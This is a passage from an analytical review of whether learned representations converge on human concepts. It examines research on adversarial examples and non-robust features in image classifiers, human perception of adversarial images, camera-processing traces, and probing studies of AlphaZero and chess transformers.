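A non-robust feature could be a real regularity in the data and still be part of something people see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many such features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The part looks like noise in isolation, and a tiny change can erase or imitate it, but in ordinary photographs it appears with the rest of the animal. They contrast such features with dataset artefacts unrelated to the visible object.

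To distinguish the two, they trained networks on adversarial examples relabelled so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on robustified images, which should contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network that had learned unrelated artefacts should do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random labels scored between 21% and 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. Those trained with deterministic labels, which control for leakage, scored between 11% and 14%.

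The second result is only slightly better than guessing, but Springer and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because the visible shapes in the training set bias this network towards wrong answers. On nine ImageNet categories, the deterministic version scored between 22% and 24%, while guessing would score 11% if the categories are equally common.

The test depends on robustified images being free of separate fragile patterns, and they probably are not. Crawford and colleagues examined a network trained on robustified images and found that attackers could alter its features about as easily as those of an ordinary network. They also used its representations to build a further dataset. As with an ordinary network, the resulting images looked like the random pictures they had started from rather than the pictures whose labels they carried. They suggest that robust features are partly made of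 non-robust ones, so a network can learn the fragile parts without the robust whole. This agrees with the entanglement account, but it is hard to rule out that the robustifying procedure also leaves some unrelated patterns behind.

Springer and colleagues also found that networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones. They tested a standard network on images rebuilt from the representations of other networks. It scored 58.3% when the other network was also standard and 79.9% when the other network had been trained to resist very small attacks. The score fell back to 56.3% for networks trained against much larger attacks. Adversarial examples aimed at a particular wrong label also transferred much better when the researchers used a slightly robust network to make them.

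If the entanglement account is right, some non-robust features are evidence about noses and whiskers, for which people already have concepts. The network would differ from people in the level of detail it relies on. But noses and whiskers are illustrations, and the experiments did not identify which patterns the networks used.

### Interference between stored features

Some adversarial changes may instead exploit the way a network stores ordinary features, without targeting a separate pattern in the image. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the representation, and the network can measure how strongly the feature is present by how far the representation extends in that direction. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

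If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, the reading for feature j is

reading = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i.

The second term is interference, which usually stays small because an ordinary image contains only a few of the features the network can represent. The network can also learn a threshold and ignore readings below it.

Suppose that "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features and that the network ignores any "cat" reading below 0.4. An ordinary picture of a truck contains three of the 50 at full strength, so the network ignores the resulting interference of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. An attacker then makes a very faint change to the picture that raises all 50 by 0.2. This adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0 to the "cat" reading, which rises to 1.3, as if the picture contained a cat, although none of the 50 features has changed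 much. The attacker can do the same at the next layer, so the errors build up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this explanation on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network can store more features when each is rarely present, so the researchers controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features appeared. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, although robustness temporarily improved when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in a non-robust network as in a robust one.

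They could not directly measure or control superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild each representation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained classifiers, which suggests that these classifiers store fewer overlapping features. Adversarial images also activated more dictionary entries than ordinary images did, averaging 351 compared with 126 in the last stage of the network. Both findings fit the account, but they are indirect evidence.

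*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) made more exact predictions. In its artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Since the researchers can recalculate the correct answer after any change to the input, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

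The most efficient attack for turning class j into class k should change each input in proportion to how well its stored direction lines up with wₖ − wⱼ, where wₖ and wⱼ are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. The attacks found by projected gradient descent matched this prediction with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where random directions score 0 and a perfect match scores 1. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

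The same experiments suggest why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the inputs were statistically independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain classes tended to occur together, the networks tended towards the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Networks can therefore share a vulnerability because similar data lead them to pack ordinary features in similar ways, even if the images contain no further predictive pattern.

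In image classifiers, the effect's strength depended on compression. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between class directions to predict an attack's side effects, such as the suppression of "horse" when an attack changes "truck" to "car". With CIFAR-10's ten classes compressed into two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the classifier was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes a network use fewer dimensions, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary.

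The superposition and non-robust feature accounts are compatible, and Elimadi (2026) combined them in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* He proposed that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less interference. He used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis but made 70 of the 100 features non-robust in advance by multiplying them by 0.2, and multiplied the other 30 by 6. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity he tried, while the ordinary network dropped none of them at the two highest levels.

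The match is exact, but Elimadi's set-up makes it fairly easy to get. The attacker could change the input by a total length of about 1, while a non-robust feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could overwhelm any of them. His networks also reconstruct their input rather than predict labels. "Non-robust" therefore means "weak" here, and nobody has yet tested the explanation on features that help a real classifier.

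### How much each account explains

Crawford and colleagues measured the split between bugs and features most directly. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights and measured how much an adversarial change altered the copies' combined output. They then divided the result by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two categories. A score near 1 means the copies treat the altered image like a picture from another category, and a score near 0 means the change exploits a bug in the attacked network.

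In the table, successful attacks with scores below 0.10 count as bugs. The attack limit is the largest change allowed to each pixel value, measured in steps of 1/255. A dash means the authors did not report the share for that limit.

| Attack limit | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: bugs | Adversarially trained network: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained network: bugs |
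|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, bugs therefore account for most successful attacks at the smallest limit and almost none at a limit of 8. The split depends on the cut-off, since only 23.1% of the attacks at the smallest limit score below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues think bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

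Other evidence suggests that the distinction is more than a matter of definition. When the researchers randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, 95.1% of the standard ones kept their wrong label, while 85.7% of those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one. A training method that makes a network less sensitive to changes in its own weights cut the share of bugs at the smallest limit from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

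However, a high score shows only that similar networks trained on the same data react to an attack in the same way, and shared interference was enough to cause this in Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task. It does not prove that the attack altered a separate regularity in the images, so some of what Crawford and colleagues count as features could be interference between ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that interference could also explain the relabelling results, because an attack would contain a mixture of useful features from which a new network could learn.

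Nobody has measured comparable shares for the other two accounts. The entanglement experiments give a lower bound on how well a network can do with small pieces of larger patterns, but they do not measure what proportion of non-robust features are such pieces. For superposition, the correlations of 0.16 to 0.89 describe only how well overlaps in the final layer predict an attack's side effects. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot quantify superposition's contribution, because that would require changing the amount of superposition in a real classifier and measuring the effect on its robustness.

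## Does a feature that people cannot see count against shared concepts?

Ilyas and colleagues did not test whether people can see non-robust features. Other researchers have found that people shown adversarial images respond to some of the same changes as networks do, though usually much more weakly.

### How people respond to adversarial images

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. A flickering pattern then replaced the photograph, and the viewer chose between two categories, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers designed each adversarial change to fool ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does. The changes shifted pixels by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is visible, but people with unlimited time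 generally still named the right animal.

Any disturbance might cause mistakes in so short a glimpse, so the researchers also showed the same changes flipped upside down, which keeps the amount of disturbance but no longer lines it up with the picture. People made more mistakes when the changes were the right way up. In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted answer more than half the time for all three pairs of categories, which a loss of image quality alone would not explain.

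The effect is small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the adversarial changes raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped ones. Some of this increase may come from changes that hide useful detail, since people with unlimited time still misjudged 13.5% of altered cat and dog pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

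The main experiments used fainter changes and no time limit, with nearly 400 people in each. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph and picked the one that looked more like a given category. In one version, both copies might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People's choices depended on which category the researchers asked about, so they were not just picking the less distorted copy. Across three experiments, their choices matched the networks' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In the omelette version, with changes of at most two brightness steps, people's choices matched the networks' 52% of the time. The choices of a network not used to design the changes matched 85.3% of the time.

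Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a far larger effect when they used an adversarially trained network to design the changes. Their participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. Changes designed by an ordinary network barely affected the answers. When the adversarially trained network designed changes of the same size, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When a change was designed to make people see a particular animal, they chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The largest changes, if spread evenly over the picture, would shift each pixel value by about 20 of the 255 steps, and random noise of that size does not change people's answers.

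This result supports shared features more strongly than the others do. The networks differed only in whether, and how strongly, their training penalised them for changing their answer after a small alteration. They were not taught what a beak or a fin was, yet they learned features that people also respond to. The match was incomplete, since people needed changes about twice as large as networks did for the same disruption. It also depended on the strength of the training, because changes designed using a network trained against weaker attacks had less effect on people.

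### Guessing what the machine will answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns or coloured static that a network labels as a familiar object, such as a bagel or a robin. Others were digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects altered to mislead a network. In every experiment, more than 80% of participants matched the machine's answers more often than chance would predict.

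Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this measure. In the test with 48 possible labels, a participant who matched the machine on just two of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. By their calculation, 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing too. They then calculated the average agreement from the same data.

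| Pictures and choice of labels | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
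| Photographs with an altered corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

People do agree with networks about these pictures, but much of the agreement seems to come from educated guesses. Dujmović and colleagues showed people an orange curve that a network had labelled a volcano, and offered other labels that also fitted an orange curve, such as "table lamp". When they offered such alternatives for ten pictures, agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement on newly generated static was no better than chance. The researchers also chose pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. Two networks agreed on these more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10%.

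In that last result, machines clearly converged with one another and not with people. However, the pictures were unlike anything the machines or people had learned from, so the result is weak evidence about which features they share on ordinary photographs. Forced choice also makes weak recognition hard to distinguish from lucky guessing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to its test for this reason.

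Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could guess the machine's answer when an attacker makes thousands of tiny changes across a photograph. They attribute this to the limits of human eyesight, since some of the changes are too small to alter any pixel on a screen. If so, such examples show that people and machines differ in their senses rather than their concepts. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make mistakes when someone visibly changes an object's colour or pose, which suggests that the networks rely on features people can see but ignore. The eyesight explanation is plausible for the faintest changes, but it can't account for mistakes caused by visible ones.

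### Useful artefacts

A pattern that people cannot see may not belong to the thing in the picture. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has overlooked a possibility between random noise and real features, namely artefacts. An artefact is a systematic pattern produced by the way an instrument or method interacts with the world. A lens flare, for example, helps predict where the light source is, but it is not part of the scene, and its appearance depends on the lens.

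Buckner also gives an example from his own life. On a cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance that spreads across the field of vision. He had no other auras during his time in Germany, so having one perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call the aura a property of the forest.

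Scientists can use an artefact once they understand how it arises. If someone approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, gives the wrong height but reliably marks where the jump is, so an analyst who understands it can use it to find the jump. Buckner suggests that scientists might treat some non-robust features the same way, as useful for certain purposes.

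Buckner warns against assuming that every pattern people cannot see is an artefact. Some animals have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong, real contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dark to most people. To tell such patterns from artefacts, he proposes checking whether a feature turns up under several different methods, and whether changing it has effects in the world, since removing an artefact produced by the observer would not change the thing observed.

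Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods is close to the first of these checks. Non-robust features did much worse in it than robust ones, which suggests, but does not prove, that many non-robust features are artefacts of learning from labels. The second check is hard to apply to photographs, because editing a picture never changes the animal in it. One has to ask instead whether a pattern came from the animal, like the texture of a dog's nose, or from the file, like compression noise.

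If a feature is an artefact, it is weak evidence that the world contains regularities people miss. But the network still relies on it, and anyone inspecting the network still has to make sense of it. Buckner's argument therefore supports the claim about the world more strongly than the claim about what learners end up using.

### The argument against convergence

The case against the natural abstraction hypothesis can be set out as follows:

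1. Image classifiers are capable learners, and they rely on non-robust features.
2. Non-robust features are real regularities in the world.
3. People cannot see these features or learn to use them.
4. A learner that relies on a feature people cannot use has a concept that people cannot share.
5. Therefore, capable learners do not converge on human-usable concepts.

The relabelling experiments support the claim in premise 1 that classifiers rely on these features. It is less clear whether classifiers count as capable learners, since they do well on photographs similar to their training data but often badly on distorted ones.

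Premise 2 is true of at most some features. Some adversarial changes exploit bugs in a single network, and the medical-image results suggest that other features depend on how a dataset's images were made.

The first half of premise 3 is nearly right for ordinary networks, because people respond only slightly to changes designed using these networks. Researchers have hardly tested the second half. Zhou and Firestone's participants got better at matching pictures of static to labels over eight trials. They may have been learning, but they could also have improved by ruling out pictures they had already used, because all eight stayed on screen throughout.

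Evidence from medicine suggests that people can learn to recognise patterns they miss at first. According to *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, people with no medical training learned to recognise obviously abnormal mammograms at above-chance rates after about 600 practice cases. Those abnormalities were already visible, so the result is only weak evidence about whether people can learn to recognise fainter patterns.

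People can sometimes describe part of a pattern that they do not notice. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that eye doctors do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the back of the eye. Neural networks have reached a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a simple statistical model scored 0.779 on young adults. That model used only measurements that doctors can name, such as the angle of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc. The scores come from different groups of patients, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of what the named measurements leave unexplained.

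### Concepts and cues

The retina example also casts doubt on premise 4. The network uses an unfamiliar pattern to detect the patient's sex, a concept everybody has. Two learners can share a concept but use different evidence, or cues, to decide whether it applies, as when one birdwatcher knows a species by its song and another by the colour of its legs.

The earlier example of a robust cue A and a fragile cue B shows how this relates to natural latents. These are the variables that explain all the dependence between parts of a system and can be recovered from some of those parts. Suppose we split cue B's 2,500 noisy pixels into any two halves.

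The average over one half has a mean of 0.1 times the label, and averaging cuts the noise from a standard deviation of 1 per pixel to 1/√1250, or about 0.028. The mean is therefore about 3.5 standard deviations from zero, so either half gives the correct label about 99.98% of the time. Seeing one half reduces the uncertainty about the label from one bit to less than 0.003 bits, so the label very nearly meets the redundancy condition. It also meets the mediation condition, because the two halves are independent once the label is known.

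The label is therefore a natural latent to a good approximation, even though an attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.2 can make both halves of the image point to the wrong label. Redundancy protects against losing part of the image, but this attack pushes every part in the same direction. An attacker who shifted only a tenth of the pixels would reduce the overall average from 0.1 to 0.08 times the label, and its sign would still be wrong only about 3 times in 100,000. The conditions for a natural latent also concern the images a learner normally sees, which don't include attacked ones.

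Cue A, by contrast, is robust but is not a natural latent. It is wrong 5% of the time, so someone who had worked out the label from the pixels would still have about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the cue. Evidence that a feature is easy to attack is therefore not evidence that it fails to be a natural latent.

This defence creates a problem for supporters of the hypothesis. People chose the categories in these experiments and labelled the training images, so any network that learned the task had to track familiar concepts. Its success is not evidence that learners find such concepts by themselves. The labels left open only which cues the networks would use, and these often differed from the cues people use.

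One could also use the distinction to dismiss any strange feature as a cue for some familiar label. A feature is more than a cue if it explains connections in the data that the label does not.

### A predictive pattern with no familiar concept behind it

Even if we know that a photograph shows a dog, its left and right halves are still related, because the same camera took both and the same software sharpened and compressed them. A variable that explains all the dependence between the halves must include the traces left by the camera and software. The definition of a natural latent does not depend on what people care about, so such a variable can qualify as readily as "dog".

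Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for camera and processing traces in 47 image networks, none of which had been trained to identify cameras. Using linear probes, they could tell how much an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized, with accuracies above 80% for some networks trained to match pictures with text. These differences are often too subtle for people to see.

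To test for traces of the camera itself, they covered 95% of each picture so that the networks could no longer recognise its contents. For every network trained on pictures and text, a probe could still identify the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and for some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine manufacturers. The trace is weak, but part of it survives in the remaining 5% of the picture, as we would expect if it were spread across the whole image.

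These traces can also alter what a network appears to recognise. Ramos and colleagues classified images by finding the most similar ones in a network's representation. This worked better when an image had been processed in the same way as other images of the same object, and worse when it had been processed in the same way as images of different objects. If most of the dog photos in a collection came from phones and most of the wolf photos from older cameras, a classifier could do well on new photos from that collection by relying partly on the type of camera.

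This is a problem for the strict form of the existing-concepts reading, in which learners have only human concepts. Engineers can name compression and sharpening, but nobody has an everyday concept for the combined trace that a particular lens, sensor and piece of software leave in a picture, and nobody uses that trace to tell animals apart. Yet several kinds of network represent parts of it.

A feature that people cannot see is less of a problem for the usable-concepts reading, because people might learn to recognise it. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), 20 volunteers tried to tell which of three large image collections a picture came from. They generally scored between 40% and 60%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and some noticed clues such as the white backgrounds common in one collection. Most found the task difficult, but they could evidently learn some of the differences.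 To show that the remaining differences are alien, someone would have to train people properly and find that they still could not recognise them.

The traces also vary with training. They were strongest in networks trained on pictures and text, and experiments by Ramos and colleagues suggest that this is because those networks are trained on few artificially altered copies of images. Training on cropped, recoloured and blurred copies makes it less useful for a network to encode how a picture was processed.

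### Are the classifiers just immature?

Callum McDougall attributes the adversarial results to the input data. He says the shape of the data leads the classifier to misidentify the dimension people care about, as when it relies on the thin direction in the model with two clouds of points. He treats this as an example of the confused concepts that Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of networks, expects networks to form before they reach human-like ones. McDougall similarly suggests that some classifiers rely on texture instead of shape because they learn from still pictures, while people evolved to deal with moving objects in three dimensions.

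He concedes that more data of the same kind may not solve the problem. He thinks the kind of data matters, because many concepts are not expressed in the data available. He also agrees with Ilyas and colleagues that robust and interpretable networks will require building human assumptions into training.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives some support to the concession. It used hundreds of training runs on CIFAR-10 to project that reaching human-level robustness would take an impractical amount of compute. Its study of human performance involved only three people, and the projection might not hold for richer data or better methods. Still, the projection is a reason to doubt that scaling up current approaches alone would close the gap.

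The concession weakens the hypothesis considerably. If people must add their own assumptions before a network learns human concepts, the network has not converged on those concepts independently. A supporter could explain any such failure by saying that the network was too immature or saw the wrong data. If "mature" just means "has human-like concepts", the hypothesis is true by definition, and no result could count against it.

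To make the claim testable again, its supporters would need a measure of maturity that does not refer to human concepts. One candidate is accuracy on pictures from cameras, places and lighting conditions absent from training. A network that relies on traces that one camera leaves in its pictures will do badly on this test, whether or not anyone can understand its features.

The hypothesis would then predict that as networks improve on this measure, their features become more like ours, even if nobody trains them to resist attacks. Researchers could check this with Veerabadran and colleagues' method. If the prediction is right, the changes that mislead better networks should affect people more, and the gap between 52% and 85.3% should shrink. McDougall's explanation also implies that networks trained on video should rely more on shape than networks trained on still pictures.

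Some indirect evidence supports this prediction. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which networks became harder to attack when trained on more images or on several tasks at once. They also found that people preferred adversarial images generated with networks that compare distant parts of a picture over those generated with networks that build up from local patches. The networks that compare distant parts also relied more on shape and coped better with noise. But a network could become harder to attack while using features that people do not share, so robustness alone would not confirm the prediction.

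The prediction would fail if a network recognised objects as well as people do across unfamiliar cameras and settings, but attackers could still mislead it with changes that had no effect on people. Immaturity could then no longer explain the network's errors. If people practised on those changes with feedback and still could not learn to recognise them, that would also count against the usable-concepts reading.

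## How far do chess networks represent positions in human terms?

AlphaZero is a cleaner test of convergence on human concepts than image classifiers, which learn categories that people chose. It learned chess without any human games, so if its network represents ideas such as king safety, it did not learn them from people.

### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For each chess position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The search simulates promising moves and replies, using the network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. It usually selects better moves than the network would alone. During training, the program plays against itself with 800 simulations per move, and the network learns to predict the search's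 move probabilities and the final result. As the network improves, the search improves too, which produces better games for further training.

The main study of this network is *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022). In a longer first version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) give a further reason to study the network. AlphaZero plays far better than any person, whereas researchers had previously found human concepts only in networks that were no better than people at their tasks.

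The test has two limitations. The network's input has a separate grid for each kind of piece, so the network did not have to learn that the board contains bishops and pawns. McGrath and colleagues also examined only the network, whereas AlphaZero's superhuman strength comes from the network and search together.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as any rule that computes a number from a position. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote a formula that evaluates a position by adding up scores for factors such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility and king safety. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops.

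They drew positions from 100,000 recorded human games and fitted a linear probe for each concept, at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training. Most probes learned from about 100,000 positions, and none from fewer than 50,000. Each layer's representation contains 16,384 numbers, enough for a probe to pick up chance patterns, so the researchers made the probes sparse. The fitting procedure minimises

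prediction error + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where the w's are the probe's weights and λ sets the price of using them. A weight stays at zero unless it improves the prediction by more than it costs.

For numerical concepts, the score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions on new positions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing also scores 0.

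A probe can succeed just because the answer is obvious from the board, so McGrath and colleagues fitted the same probes to the raw input and to an untrained network with random weights. If a probe on the trained network scores above both baselines, the network must have learned to compute something that makes the concept easier to read. They also fitted probes to random labels as a control, and these probes scored zero everywhere.

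For many concepts, probe scores stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically climbed over the first ten of its 20 layers and then levelled off. The probe for Stockfish's total score, which combines all the factors, reached an r² above 0.75 by layer ten. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move improved steadily through the whole network.

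Some concepts never became readable, and most of these involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the probes' sparsity is partly responsible, because a board usually has more pawns than any other kind of piece and a probe needs many weights to track them.

The researchers also tried to predict the network's value output from human concepts. When they used only the difference between the two sides' counts of each piece, the pieces' relative values approached those in chess textbooks by 128,000 training steps. With a broader set of concepts, material mattered first, and king safety, mobility and threats became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He too found that the program first learned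 the value of pieces and then improved at judging attacks on the king.

A second training run, from different random weights, produced very similar results for the concepts, but the choice of moves was less consistent. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred a different reply. Experts consider the two replies about equally good.

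These results are good evidence that chess networks use existing human concepts, but not that they use only those, because probes cannot detect unfamiliar concepts.

### Where the human formulas stop fitting

Some of the scores in Stockfish's formula became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations later in training. The threats score became easier to predict at first and then harder. The material score became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 steps, while AlphaZero was still getting stronger.

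Stockfish's material score combines a count of pieces with adjustments for the position. McGrath and colleagues found that a simpler measure, based only on the number of pieces, was easier to read from deeper layers. Those layers therefore seem to still represent material, but no longer Stockfish's adjustments.

The threats score also combines facts about which threats exist with judgments about how much each one matters. Probes could accurately detect specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Either the network weighs threats differently from Stockfish's programmers, or it spreads the information over too many numbers for a sparse probe to collect.

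Probes recovered some scores best from an early layer and less well from later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information in a further calculation and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. The first explanation fits Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which is based on the combination of pieces each side has. Probes could recover it from early layers but not from the last one, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of the network's value output.

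The largest errors of the total-score probe also had a pattern. In 12 of the worst 0.05% of test positions, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen. The disagreement is greatest halfway through an exchange of queens, when Black has taken White's queen and White is about to take back. The formula scores the board as it stands, with White a queen down, while the probe's higher score suggests that the network already accounts for the recapture.

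McGrath and colleagues attribute this to a difference in search. Stockfish searches further ahead during exchanges, so its formula does not need to account for the recapture. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to predict some of what follows. The network therefore accounts for more of what is coming than the human-written formula does, though not necessarily more than Stockfish as a whole. Any beginner can understand that a queen is about to be taken, so the probe's errors came from a crude label rather than an unfamiliar concept.

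The later layers are a better place to look for unfamiliar concepts. Since most scores level off by layer ten, the second half of the network must be choosing moves or computing features not on the researchers' list. McGrath and colleagues also split the representations into recurring patterns without human labels. They could interpret some of these patterns, but most in the later layers remain unexplained.

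### Do the late layers become alien?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, make a much stronger claim about late layers. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. It reads a chess position as a line of text and plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves.

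In one study, researchers fitted probes for six strategic concepts, using positions labelled by experts. In early layers, the most accurate type of probe recognised the concepts about 77% to 86% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers conclude that early layers represent chess much as people do and that late ones drift towards "alien representations".

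The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that randomises the starting arrangement of the pieces behind the pawns, so memorised openings help little. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the best type of probe.

| Concept | Fitted and tested on standard chess | Fitted on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Fitted and tested on Chess960 |
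|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

In Lomasov and colleagues' figures, all three types of probe scored between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points lower on Chess960 than on standard chess, a smaller drop than the 10–20% they describe. They take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But a probe may also do worse on a new kind of position because the probe itself does not transfer well, even if the network represents the concept in both. With only 40 positions per concept, a few unusual ones could also shift the result by several points.

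Other evidence counts against pure memorisation. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess transformer of the same size and tested it on positions very unlike its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. A network that only recalled familiar positions should have failed these tests, although they concern the rules and the quality of play rather than strategic concepts.

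Lomasov and colleagues showed that six familiar concepts become harder to read in late layers. They did not test whether people could learn what those layers represent, so calling the representations "alien" goes beyond their evidence. The concepts could become harder to read for several more ordinary reasons.

One possibility is that late layers keep only what the network needs for choosing a move. This is easiest to see in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, explain that Leela's network scores each move using only its final representations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches. Information about the rest of the board can affect a move's score only if earlier layers have passed it to those squares. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026),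 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that the influence on Leela's chosen move became more concentrated with depth. By the last layer, almost all of the influence from the most important features was on those two squares.

Even information familiar to humans, such as a follow-up move, can disappear in this way. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used probes to read later moves in the sequence predicted by Leela's network. The probes' accuracy rose through the layers and then dropped sharply at the last one, probably because the output depends on the next move and the later ones are of little use for it.

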